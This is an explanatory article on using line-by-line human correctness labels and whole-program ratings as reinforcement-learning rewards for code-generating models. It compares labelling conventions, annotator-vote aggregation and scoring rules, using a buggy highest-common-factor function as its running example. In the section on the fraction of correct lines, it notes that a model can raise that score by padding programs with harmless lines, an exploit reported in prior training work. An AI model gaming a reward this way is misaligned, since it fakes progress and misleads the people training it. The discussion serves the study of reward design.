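# Line-by-line human correctness labels and whole-output ratings as feedback on generated code

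## Background: rating a whole program and labelling its lines

A language model writes a program, like any other text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Training on existing code initially sets those probabilities, and developers then adjust them with feedback. The model writes some programs, people or automatic checks judge them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like the better ones. When people do the judging, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

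People can judge a program as a whole or line by line. A whole-output rating is a single judgement of the complete program, given as pass or fail, a grade, or a rank against other programs. A line label marks one line as correct or wrong, so a six-line program receives six labels. Line labels take more work, but they show where the errors are, which a single rating does not. They also require deciding what it means for one line to be wrong, which is unnecessary for a pass or fail verdict.

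### How feedback trains a model

In each round of RLHF, the model receives a programming problem and samples one or more programs. Annotators judge the programs, and a procedure turns their judgements into a reward, a number that the training algorithm tries to maximise. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward programs more probable and low-reward ones less so. The next round starts with fresh samples.

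Turning human judgements into rewards usually takes a second model. *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which an annotator ranks several programs and developers train a reward model on the rankings to predict how people would rate programs nobody has looked at. Wong and Tan instead have several annotators mark the lines of each program, and compute the reward from the marks with a formula. They update the code-generating model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change small.

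Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, also train with PPO, and they write out the quantity to maximise. It is the average, over problems x and sampled programs y, of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model π has moved from its starting version π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well.

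Unlike an essay, code can be checked by running it. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a set input and compares the result with the expected one. Dai and colleagues base their basic reward, R, on such tests. R is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, studied what six models from 2022 and 2023 wrote for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with 7.7 tests each on average, and found 19 incorrect programs that passed every test. Tests can also fail correct programs. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, audited the hardest tasks in more than 30 current benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of them as broken. One task had tests for exact strings and log formats not specified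 in the instructions, so a correct program fails.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as a reward of 1 or 0 from unit tests. Process supervision gives feedback on the separate steps that lead to the result, and for code the natural step is the line. Dai and colleagues criticize the outcome reward as sparse because it arrives once, after the last line, and doesn't show which part of a failed program was wrong. In mathematics, people had another reason to check steps, since a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Dai and colleagues think this matters less for code, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, and they want line feedback mainly as a denser signal to learn from.

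People can give feedback at a different level of detail from the one the algorithm receives. Wong and Tan's annotators judge each line of a program, but the algorithm receives a single reward for the whole program, equal to the fraction of lines judged correct.

### The running example

Wong and Tan illustrate their method with a short Python function meant to return the highest common factor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. In Python, `%` gives the remainder of a division.

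```
1  def hcf(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
3          c = a
4          b = a % b
5          a = b
6      return a
```

The method behind it is Euclid's. Replace the pair (a, b) by the pair (b, remainder of a divided by b), and go on until the second number is 0; the first is then the answer. For 12 and 8 the pairs run (12, 8), (8, 4), (4, 0), and the answer is 4. The function above does something else:

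| Line just run | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 12 | 8 | – |
| 3: `c = a` | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 4: `b = a % b` | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 5: `a = b` | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3: `c = a` | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: `b = a % b` | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5: `a = b` | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The function `hcf` returns 0 whenever its loop runs, because line 5 makes `a` equal to `b` at the end of every pass and the loop stops only when `b` is 0. It is correct only if `b` is 0 from the start. For example, `hcf(7, 0)` returns 7, so a test suite with only that input would miss the bug.

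An annotator who gives a whole-output rating marks this function as a fail, the same rating an empty file would get. Line labels distinguish the two. Wong and Tan label a correct line 1 and a wrong line −1, and the solution they print beside the function changes line 3 to `c = b` and line 5 to `a = c`. Judged against that solution, the function's lines are labelled 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. The two −1 labels point to the temporary variable c, which is a useful hint because line 4 overwrites b without the function having saved the old value, and the next pass needs that value.

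### Two conventions for a wrong line

Wong and Tan ask annotators to mark a line as correct if it is error-free and wrong if it is buggy, but this doesn't define what makes a line buggy. Their illustration checks the marks against a stored solution, which amounts to the repair convention that a line is wrong if a chosen fix changes or deletes it. This convention is old in research on fault localization, the automatic ranking of lines in a broken program by how suspicious they are. According to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018), it is common practice to count whatever the developer's patch modifies or deletes as faulty.

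It is easy to apply, since comparing two files yields the labels, but the labels depend on which correction is chosen. Python can assign two variables at once, so another programmer might keep line 3 and replace lines 4 and 5 with `a, b = b, a % b`. This also works, because it produces the same pairs as Euclid's algorithm. Lines 4 and 5 are now the wrong ones, and line 3, which the printed solution changes, is unnecessary but harmless. A third programmer might use the old `a` that line 3 saves, by deleting line 4 and adding `b = c % b` after line 5. This version also returns 4 for 12 and 8, and line 4 is then the only existing line to mark as wrong.

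Real patches also don't always match the fault exactly. *An Anatomy of 488 Faults from Defects4J* (van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) manually examines 488 faults from a widely used collection of Java bugs, each stored with the patch that fixed it. In one case, the patch deletes a whole `if` block that returns null for strings with a certain beginning, although deleting only the faulty return statement inside it would have been enough. In another, the program chooses between two return values, one of them wrong, and the patch removes the choice when it could have replaced the wrong value with the right one. An annotator who marks only the return statement in the first case has located the fault more precisely than the patch does, but would lose points against an answer key made from the patch.

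A sensible refinement is to choose the fix closest to what the model seems to have been trying to do. Wang and colleagues did this when they located errors in 557 wrong programs, debugging each one along the lines of the model's own approach rather than simply comparing it with the benchmark's reference solution. This avoids many spurious "wrong" labels. It helps little in choosing among the three fixes for the `hcf` function, because they all follow Euclid's method.

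Dai and colleagues use a different rule, the prefix convention, which doesn't require choosing a fix. A line is labelled correct if the program up to and including that line can be continued into a complete program that passes all the tests, and wrong if it can't. Any continuation of a longer beginning is also a continuation of a shorter one, so a correct line never follows a wrong one. In practice, they approximate the rule by having the model attempt a number of completions.

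In `hcf`, the first three lines are fine, as the fix with the double assignment proves. Line 4 is the first wrong line, because no continuation after it can be correct for all inputs. After the first four lines run on either (12, 5) or (12, 10), a and c hold 12 and b holds 2. Any continuation therefore returns the same answer for both inputs, but the highest common factor of 12 and 5 is 1, and that of 12 and 10 is 2. The solution that Wong and Tan print still contains line 4 unchanged.

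The argument holds only if the tests cover both inputs. If the test suite contained only `hcf(12, 8) == 4`, a model could make any beginning of the program pass by adding `return 4`, and the labels would be useless.

| Line | Printed solution (`c = b`, `a = c`) | Double assignment | Reordered lines | Prefix convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `def hcf(a, b):` | correct | correct | correct | correct |
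| 2: `while b != 0:` | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 3: `c = a` | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 4: `b = a % b` | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5: `a = b` | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 6: `return a` | correct | correct | correct | wrong |

Only the first two lines get the same mark under every convention. The repair convention marks the lines a reader would change, whereas the prefix convention marks every line from the point where a writer could no longer complete the program correctly without going back. A model writes from top to bottom and cannot go back, so the prefix convention fits training rather well. It seems less natural for human annotators, who would have to decide whether some unseen continuation would be correct, and would have to mark `return a` as wrong because of a mistake two lines above it.

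### Relative correctness

Software engineers have tried to define a wrong line without choosing a fix and without depending on the order in which the program was written. Bergstra (2012), in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, notes that the testing literature uses the word "fault" very often but hardly ever explains it. He regards correctness as a property of the whole program, so an engineer may be unable to show that a program is correct and still be far from locating a fault in it.

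*What is a fault?* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2017) criticises the standard definitions of a fault. An IEEE standard defines it as "an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program", which explains one undefined word with another and omits the specification, the statement of what the program is for. The paper also describes what people do when they call part of a program faulty. They guess what the designer wanted from that part. They take the other parts for granted, though a change elsewhere might have fixed the same failure. And they suppose that some change would make the program better, without defining "better". An annotator who marks line 3 of `hcf` as wrong does all three, guessing that c should hold b, assuming that line 4 stays, and supposing that a change to line 3 would improve the program.

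Their own proposal rests on relative correctness, an idea that Ali Mili and his co-authors have developed over several papers. For a given specification, a program's competence domain is the set of inputs on which it does what the specification requires. For ordinary deterministic programs, one program is strictly more-correct than another if its competence domain contains all of the other's inputs and at least one more. A fault is any part of a program that can be replaced to make the program strictly more-correct. The part can be a symbol, a statement, or several statements in different places. Repair can therefore proceed in steps. *Toward a theory of program repair* (2023) starts from the premise that repairing a program means making it more-correct, not necessarily correct.

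An example in Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, shows how badly faults behave when one tries to count them. A program should add up the elements of an array a from position 1 to position N. It starts its counter i at 0, runs while i < N, and adds a[i] each time, so it sums positions 0 to N − 1. Its competence domain consists of the arrays in which a[0] happens to equal a[N]. There are two ways to put it right:

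- start i at 1 and run while i < N + 1;
- leave the counter alone and add a[i+1] in place of a[i].

Either fix makes the program correct. The first changes both the starting value and the loop condition, and neither change helps without the other, so the two together count as one fault. Applying both fixes produces another wrong program, which sums positions 2 to N + 1. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili say that the original has a fault density of 2 (it contains two faults) and a fault depth of 1 (one repair makes it correct). The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor measure of how far it is from being correct.

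The definition removes the need to choose a fix, but applied to `hcf` it produces marks that hardly any annotator would give. For a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 0, the function's competence domain is the inputs with b = 0. If only line 3 or only line 4 is replaced by another assignment, line 5 still comes last and makes a equal to b, so the function still returns 0 whenever the loop has run. Neither line is therefore a fault by itself under the definition, although the prefix convention makes line 4 the first wrong line and the printed solution changes line 3. Line 5 is a fault because replacing it with `a = a` makes the function return its first input, which is correct whenever a divides b, as with 4 and 8. Line 6 is also a fault because replacing it with `return max(a, 1)`, though an absurd repair, enlarges the competence domain: the function would return 1 instead of 0, which is correct for every coprime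 pair.

Relative correctness is therefore not much use as a guide for annotators, but it does separate two senses in which a program can be partly right. According to the printed solution, four of the six lines of `hcf` are correct, yet the function gives the right answer on almost none of its possible inputs. A whole-output rating can also be graded by the proportion of unit tests passed, which estimates the competence domain. Line labels measure something closer to how much of the text could be kept.

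### Where line labels fit badly

A line label cannot mark missing code. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 30% of the real bug fixes in Defects4J, the Java collection that van der Spuy and Fischer used, only added code. Before such a fix, the program is wrong even though every statement in it is correct. *A Hybrid Approach to Fine-grained Automated Fault Localization* (2021) removed these cases from its data because none of the statements was faulty by its definition. Pearson and colleagues instead count the statement just after the gap as the one to report. This took judgement, since a missing check in one of their examples could go in any of three places with the same effect. They worked out the acceptable places by hand for every real fault of omission. Omissions are also hard to repair automatically. *GLAD*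 (2022) surveyed the faults that published repair tools had fixed and found omissions to be the next level of difficulty.

Models also leave out code that a program needs. One of the 19 programs that Wang and colleagues found to be wrong after they had passed their tests is a GPT-3.5 function that writes a number x in another base. A loop collects digits as long as x is above 0, and the last line returns them. For x = 0 the loop never runs, so the function returns an empty string instead of "0". The obvious fix inserts a special case at the top and changes no existing line, so under the repair convention an annotator who understands the fault still marks every line as correct. Another fix changes the last line to `return result or "0"`, which makes that line wrong under the same convention. The prefix convention works better for this program, because later code can still make the function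 correct only until the return is written.

Many faults cover more than one line. Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of real bug fixes span several statements, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the errors in their models' programs involved several lines and often needed substantial restructuring. Line-by-line labelling therefore needs a rule for when an annotator has found a fault. Pearson and colleagues scored their tools under three rules, which required a tool to find one of the faulty statements, half of them, or all of them. The choice of rule made little difference to their comparisons between tools, but it determines whether an annotator who spots line 5 of `hcf` and misses line 3 counts as having found the fault.

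Some parts of a fault also stay hidden until others are fixed. Diallo and colleagues (in the 2017 paper) discuss a letter-counting program that counts each capital letter twice and leaves out Z. The two mistakes are in neighbouring expressions on the same line. Adding Z alone corrects no outputs, because the program would then count Z twice as well. It helps only after the double counting is fixed. An annotator can see both mistakes at once, and one label covers them because they share a line. A method that changes one expression of the original program at a time and runs the tests would miss the omission of Z.

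Current coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) also struggle with scattered faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four of them on 404 bugs whose patches change several separate places in the code. Repair rates ranged from 27% for Qwen Code to 93% for Claude Code, and were lower when the places were further apart and differed more. Codex located the most bugs, 75%. Claude Code therefore repaired more bugs than it located, which suggests that many had a working fix outside the places the study checked.

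Harmless lines cause a smaller difficulty. In the faulty `hcf` nothing reads `c`, so line 3 is dead code, and deleting it would not change what the function does. Whether the line counts as correct depends on whether the chosen fix removes it. The programmer with the double assignment could keep `c = a` or delete it, and the label would change even though the function's answer would not. Some patches in Defects4J have this problem. Its maintainers trimmed them to remove unrelated changes, but van der Spuy and Fischer still found several that mix the repair with refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does). Under the prefix convention, a dead line can never be the first wrong one.

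A bad plan carried out well is the hardest case to label. Wang and colleagues have a category called "wrong (logical) direction", and their example is a function by InCoder, a small model from 2022, that was meant to find the two numbers in a list that lie closest together. Instead, the function goes through the list keeping track of a smallest and a largest number, and returns those. Each line makes sense as a step towards finding the extremes. A fix replaces nearly the whole body, so under the repair convention almost every line is wrong, including lines that would be good in another program. The prefix convention gives nearly the opposite result. Line 4 of `hcf` was fatal because it destroyed a value, but this function never alters the list, so a continuation could ignore everything computed so far and start again after the loop. Only the final `return` counts as wrong.

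Bergstra requires a fault to be small relative to the program that contains it. His working limit is 5% of the program's length, with the parts added together if the fault is in several places. If each line counts as an instruction, a six-line function is too short to contain a fault at all. The figure is arbitrary, as he says himself, but a limit makes sense because locating a fault doesn't help when the fault is most of the program. A single verdict with a short explanation ("this finds the extremes, not the closest pair") would then be more useful than a label on every line.

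Later work puts failures of this sort in separate categories. *TGPR* (2025), a paper on models that debug their own code, lists poorly chosen algorithms and misread problem statements separately from code that goes wrong on particular inputs. It also has a category for programs that compute the right answer too slowly, in which no line yields a wrong value. Shi and colleagues examined 6,028 failed runs by agents built on three leading models of early 2026. Most of the failures were wrong factual answers, algorithmic bugs or regressions in hidden tests (changes that break something that worked before). Syntax errors, the easiest mistakes to pin to one line, still occurred occasionally.

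## How line labels are turned into a score

Wong and Tan turn the annotators' marks into a reward in three steps. For each line, they combine the annotators' votes into a probability that the line is correct. They count the lines whose probability exceeds a threshold they set at 0.5. Then they divide this count, c, by the number of lines, k, to get the fractional score, s = c/k.

### Combining the votes on one line

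Every annotator has a reliability p, the probability that he or she labels a given line correctly, and the vote of a reliable annotator should count for more. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount. Let p₀ be the probability that the line is correct before anyone has looked at it. If one annotator marks it as correct, the probability becomes

P(correct) = p·p₀ / (p·p₀ + (1 − p)(1 − p₀))

The product p·p₀ is the chance that the line is correct and the annotator recognises this. The other product is the chance that the line is wrong and the annotator misses the error.

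With more annotators, log-odds are easier to handle. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at one half, positive above it and negative below. On this scale each vote adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Wong and Tan set p₀ to one half, so the prior contributes nothing and the rule is

P(correct) = logit⁻¹(ε₁·logit(p₁) + … + εₙ·logit(pₙ))

Here ε is +1 for a "correct" vote and −1 for a "wrong" vote, and logit⁻¹(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ) converts log-odds back into a probability.

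Their `hcf` example has three annotators with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose they mark line 3 as correct, wrong and correct, respectively.

| Annotator | Reliability | Logit | Vote | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.41 | +1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | −1 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.85 | +1 | −0.85 |

The sum is −1.83, which gives a probability of 0.14 that the line is correct. The line therefore counts as wrong, although two of the three annotators called it correct. Annotator 3 is wrong 70% of the time, so the formula treats that annotator's "correct" vote as evidence that the line is wrong.

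Annotator 2 decides every line for this group, because the other two annotators' combined weight, about 1.25, is less than annotator 2's weight of 1.39. The combined verdict is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as annotator 2 alone. A plain majority vote of the three would be right 61% of the time.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this weighting rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining votes makes fewer errors if the voters err independently, their reliabilities are known, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the corresponding result for combining language models' answers, and adds that the optimal rule for equally accurate voters is a plain majority vote. Weighting therefore helps only to the extent that annotators differ in accuracy and those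 differences are known.

### What the formula assumes

A prior of one half means expecting three wrong lines in a six-line program and 25 in a 50-line program, which is too pessimistic for most code worth annotating. If 95% of lines are correct, we add logit(0.95) = 2.94 to the sum, and the three votes on line 3 give 0.75 instead of 0.14. With this prior, a line that two annotators of reliability 0.8 both mark as wrong still has a 0.54 probability of being correct. A third such annotator must also mark it as wrong for the probability to fall below one half.

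This is easy to fix. Berend and Kontorovich note that the true proportion can be estimated from data, and honeypot programs with known answers would provide an estimate if they resemble the other programs. Keeping the prior at one half and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would also select the same lines as raising the prior to 0.95 and keeping the threshold at 0.5.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives each annotator one reliability for correct and wrong lines alike. Statisticians call this the one-coin model because it treats whether a mark is right as the flip of a single biased coin. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for combining labels, describes the model's conditions as fairly restrictive. The model suits code badly because most lines are correct. If 95% of them are, an annotator who marks every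 line as correct without reading it has a reliability of 0.95 and more than twice the weight of annotator 2, though those marks contain no information.

Careful annotators can also make the two kinds of error at very different rates. Suppose an annotator marks 99% of correct lines as correct but catches only 40% of wrong ones. If 95% of lines are correct, the annotator's overall accuracy is 96%, so under the one-coin model either mark changes the odds that a line is correct by a factor of about 24. A "wrong" mark should actually divide those odds by 40, while a "correct" mark should multiply them by only 1.65.

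Negative weights can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose another annotator flags 75% of the correct lines and 95% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy is about 0.29, so the formula counts their "correct" label as evidence that a line is wrong. But they give that label to 25% of correct lines and only 5% of wrong lines, so it is fairly good evidence that the line is correct.

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the truly restrictive assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that annotators with similar training may respond similarly to the same items, and Wong and Tan's annotators were students who did the labelling as coursework. If two independent annotators with reliability 0.8 both mark a line as wrong, the probability that it is correct falls to 0.06. If the second annotator just repeats the first one's judgement, the probability should be 0.20. The line is judged wrong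 in both cases, which may be why the weights often do well even when annotators are not independent. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) cites studies of combined classifiers in which log-odds weights performed well though independence was only partly satisfied. However, treating dependent annotators as independent makes the probability too extreme, and Wong and Tan use that probability again when they update the reliabilities.

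### Updating reliability from honeypot questions

Annotators start with a common reliability and then answer honeypot questions. In Wong and Tan's experiment these were the first 19 questions. After each labelled line, the update is

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + λ·μ·logit(p̄)

The value of μ is +1 if the annotator's mark was right and −1 if it was wrong. The multiplier λ sets the size of the step, and Wong and Tan set it to 1. The last quantity, p̄, is the certainty that the answer used for checking is right. They set p̄ to 1 for honeypots.

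Logit(1) is log(1/0), which is infinite. If the printed rule is applied literally, the first honeypot line sets an annotator's reliability to exactly 1 or 0, and a right mark followed by a wrong one gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. An implementation therefore has to cap p̄ below 1. The paper's example doesn't show what the cap is, because it changes each reliability by 0.1 (from 0.6 to 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.4), and no single value of p̄ produces all three changes. The text also mentions a constant step size, so the software used in the experiments may have followed a different rule from the printed one.

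A cap stops the infinities, but the update still doesn't estimate reliability. Each right mark multiplies the annotator's odds by a constant and each wrong mark divides them by the same constant, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With p̄ capped at 0.9 and a starting value of 0.5, an annotator who gets 11 of 20 lines right ends at 0.99, one who gets 16 right ends at almost exactly 1, and one who gets 9 right ends at 0.01. The printed formula would be correct if every annotator were either always right or always wrong. A single line with a known answer would then be enough to tell which, so the infinity would be harmless.

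The obvious estimate of an annotator's reliability is the proportion of honeypot lines they labelled correctly. Berend and Kontorovich analyse this estimate and find the same problem in a milder form, because a short perfect record gives an estimate of 1 and an infinite weight. For small samples they consider the bounded weight p − ½ instead of the log-odds. The drawback is that several weaker annotators can then outvote an expert who is more likely to be right. With log-odds weights, one annotator with reliability 0.99 outweighs four with reliability 0.7 who disagree. With the bounded weights, the four win by 0.80 to 0.49.

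Another remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. Sixteen out of 20 then becomes 17 out of 22, or 0.77, and 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22, or 0.95. The result is the average reliability given the record, assuming all reliabilities were equally likely at the start.

After the honeypots, Wong and Tan check annotators against the answer computed from the annotators' own votes, with p̄ equal to the system's confidence in that answer. In the example above, the system's confidence that line 3 is wrong is 86%. One update changes the three reliabilities from 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.19, 0.96 and 0.06, though nobody has checked the true answer. Annotator 2's vote decided the verdict, and agreeing with that verdict raised annotator 2's reliability, so annotator 2 will have more influence on the next line.

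Wong and Tan acknowledge that sequential updates can drift, and sketch an alternative that fits all the weights at once using a form of logistic regression. It penalises the total size of the weights, which tends to set those of unhelpful annotators to zero. They present this as a perspective and leave using it to initialise the reliabilities for future work.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published a way around several of these difficulties in the late 1970s. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each mark to each kind of item. For line labels this comes down to two numbers per annotator, the rate of false flags and the rate of missed errors. The method doesn't need known answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied it to video snippets of people who were bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, lists the steps:

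1. Estimate the most likely label of every item from the annotators' marks.
2. Compare each annotator's marks with these labels to compute that annotator's error rates.
3. Recompute the labels, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

This method also scores annotators against answers they helped to produce. Unlike Wong and Tan's update, its second step computes proportions over all the items, so one line can't move an annotator's score from 0.6 to 0.19.

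Ibrahim and colleagues report that majority voting had error rates of 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% on three datasets labelled by paid online workers. Dawid and Skene's method reduced these to 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%. A method based on the one-coin model did worse than majority voting on all three, with error rates of 43.0%, 27.8% and 49.1%. That method also requires every annotator to label every item, so these results don't isolate the effect of the one-coin assumption.

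Dawid and Skene's method can settle on a poor solution if it starts from poor guesses, and the marks alone don't show whether a crowd is good or has swapped the meanings of "correct" and "wrong". Honeypots help with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models in this way, starting from 400 human labels and smoothing the estimated error rates towards those of accurate annotators. The same approach would suit line labels, though wrong lines are scarce. If an annotator catches half the wrong lines in 19 honeypot programs with one wrong line each, the estimated detection rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

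The vote formula also treats each line separately, although the lines of a program depend on one another. Under the prefix convention, for example, a vote on line 5 is evidence about line 6. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension of Dawid and Skene's model in which each label depends on the previous one. On three language datasets, it improved the F1 score, which combines missed and spurious labels, from 0.22 to 0.24, from 0.71 to 0.72 and from 0.66 to 0.68. Gains this small would hardly justify the added complexity, but the prefix convention ties neighbouring labels together much more tightly than language does.

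### The fraction of correct lines

Even if every line gets the right mark, the fraction c/k is a questionable score. The faulty `hcf` function scores 4/6 (0.67) when its lines are labeled against the printed solution, 5/6 against the fix that reorders the lines, and 3/6 under the prefix convention. A 50-line program that fails because of one wrong line scores 0.98.

A model can also raise the fraction without fixing anything. Adding six harmless lines to `hcf`, such as assignments to unused variables, raises the score from 4/6 to 10/12. Dai and colleagues encountered this kind of exploitation when they trained with automatic line rewards.

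Missing code is worse still. Under the repair convention, the base-conversion function that lacks a case for 0 receives a perfect score.

The threshold loses information too. A line with a probability of 0.51 adds as much to the count as one with 0.99, while a line with 0.49 adds nothing. Averaging the probabilities would avoid this jump and give the expected fraction of correct lines, if the probabilities were accurate.

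An advantage of the fraction is that annotators' mistakes change it only slightly. Suppose 2% of correct lines are still marked wrong after the votes are combined. A correct 50-line program then scores 0.98 on average, close to the 1 it should get. If the score were 1 only when every line is marked correct and 0 otherwise, 64% of correct 50-line programs would score 0.

### Additive and all-correct objectives

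*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies production lines and chains of reasoning, where one bad step spoils the result. It compares two possible training objectives, the expected number of correct steps (an additive objective) and the probability that all steps are correct. If each of H steps is independently correct with probability p, the first equals Hp and the second pᴴ. With 100 steps and 99% accuracy per step, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time. Emadi calls this an objective mismatch and concludes that systems trained on the additive objective learn to produce sequences that are mostly correct but still invalid.

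The arithmetic shows that a high fraction of correct lines can go with frequent failure, but not that training on the fraction leads in the wrong direction. In Emadi's simple model, anything that raises p raises both objectives. The objectives conflict when a model can vary in how its errors are distributed across programs. Suppose one model always writes ten-line programs with one wrong line, and another writes a perfect ten-line program half the time and one with four wrong lines otherwise. The first has the higher average fraction, 0.9 against 0.8, but it never solves a problem, while the second solves half of them.

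Directly maximising pᴴ, the probability that all H steps are correct, is also difficult. A small improvement in the per-step accuracy p changes the expected number of correct steps, Hp, at the rate H, but it changes pᴴ at the rate H·pᴴ⁻¹. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, the extra factor pᴴ⁻¹ is about 0.006, and Emadi considers this case nearly unlearnable.

That comparison uses the sum of correct steps, but Wong and Tan divide by the number of lines. The expected fraction of correct lines changes at rate 1 as per-line accuracy p changes, while the probability that all H lines are correct changes at rate H·pᴴ⁻¹. For six lines at 90% accuracy, the second rate is 3.5, so the all-correct objective responds more strongly to an improvement than the fraction does. For 100 lines at 90%, it is 0.003. The problem therefore affects long programs by a weak model but not short programs. In practice, there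 would be too few successes to learn from. At 95% accuracy, about 0.6% of 100-line programs are entirely correct, and about two-thirds of batches of 64 contain none.

Emadi proposes blending the two objectives as (1 − λ) times the additive objective plus λ times the all-correct one. This λ is unrelated to the one in the reliability update. It starts near 0 and increases as the model improves. For code, a unit-test objective can replace the all-correct one, since passing the tests is closer to what a trainer wants than having every line marked correct.

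### Other ways to combine the labels

The alternatives to the fraction of correct lines treat a single serious error differently. The product multiplies the line scores, and the minimum takes the lowest one. If each line counts as 1 or 0, both give 1 to a program with no wrong lines and 0 to any other.

The product and the minimum differ when the line scores are probabilities. Suppose line 3 of `hcf` has the probability 0.14 computed earlier, line 5 has 0.2 and the other lines have 0.9. The product is 0.02 and the minimum is 0.14. For a corrected version with 0.9 on every line, the product is 0.53 and the minimum is 0.9. The product falls with length, so a 50-line program with 0.9 on every line gets only 0.005. The minimum avoids this, but one misjudged line can determine the whole score, and repairing any other line then doesn't raise it.

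A first-error score is the number of lines before the first wrong one, divided by the total number of lines. Under the prefix convention, it always equals the fraction of lines labeled correct, because every line after the first wrong one is also labeled wrong. Under the repair convention, the two can differ: for `hcf`, the first-error score is 2/6 and the fraction is 4/6. An early mistake lowers the first-error score more than an equally damaging late one, and adding harmless lines before the error still raises it.

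Severity weights let annotators indicate how much a line matters. In the table below, a wrong line has a weight of 5, a harmless addition 0 and any other line 1, and the score is the weight of the correct lines divided by the total weight. Padding therefore doesn't raise the score, but annotators have more work to do, and somebody has to choose the scale. In a 50-line program with one fatal line, the score is 0.91 if that line has a weight of 5 and 0.49 if it has a weight of 50.

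The score can also depend on tests. In the version shown here, a program that passes all its tests scores 1, and a program that fails scores half the fraction of its lines labeled correct. Every failing program therefore scores below every passing one, and the line labels only rank the failing programs.

The table uses the repair convention, with the printed solution as the answer key for `hcf`. The six added lines are at the top of the function body, and the fatal line is line 25 of 50.

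| Rule | `hcf` | `hcf` with six added lines | 50 lines, one fatal | Corrected `hcf` | Base conversion without the case for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Product or minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First error | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Severity weights | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Gated by tests | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.5 if a test tries 0, otherwise 1 |

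Only the gate can catch the missing case, and only if its tests are better than the benchmark's own. A faulty test can also make the gate fail a correct program. The gate is still the most sensible of these rules when reasonable tests exist, because it doesn't rely on line labels to determine whether the whole program works. Wong and Tan used only the ungated fraction.

### Graded and dense rewards

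A graded reward can take values between complete failure and complete success. A dense reward arrives at many points in the output. The fractional score is graded but not dense, because PPO receives it only once per program.

The score s discards most of what the annotators recorded. Six lines can be marked in 64 different ways, but s has only seven possible values. For example, all 15 patterns with exactly two wrong lines score 0.67. PPO can partly infer which lines were wrong by comparing many programs, even though the annotators had already marked them. The small gains that Wong and Tan report after training therefore came from graded scores for whole programs, not from telling the algorithm which lines were wrong.

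To preserve information about which lines are wrong, a trainer can give a reward at the end of each line, such as +1 for a correct line and −1 for a wrong one. PPO credits each token with the rewards that arrive from that point on. The totals below are for `hcf`, using the labels from the printed solution and no discount for later rewards.

| Line | Reward at the end of the line | Total from this line on | Total with a single final score |
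|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `def hcf(a, b):` | +1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2: `while b != 0:` | +1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3: `c = a` | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4: `b = a % b` | +1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5: `a = b` | −1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 6: `return a` | +1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The totals also depend on how many lines remain, so PPO subtracts a prediction of the rewards still to come. If line 3 was predicted to be correct, the −1 makes the total at line 3 lower than the prediction. With the single score, PPO can locate the error only through its predictions.

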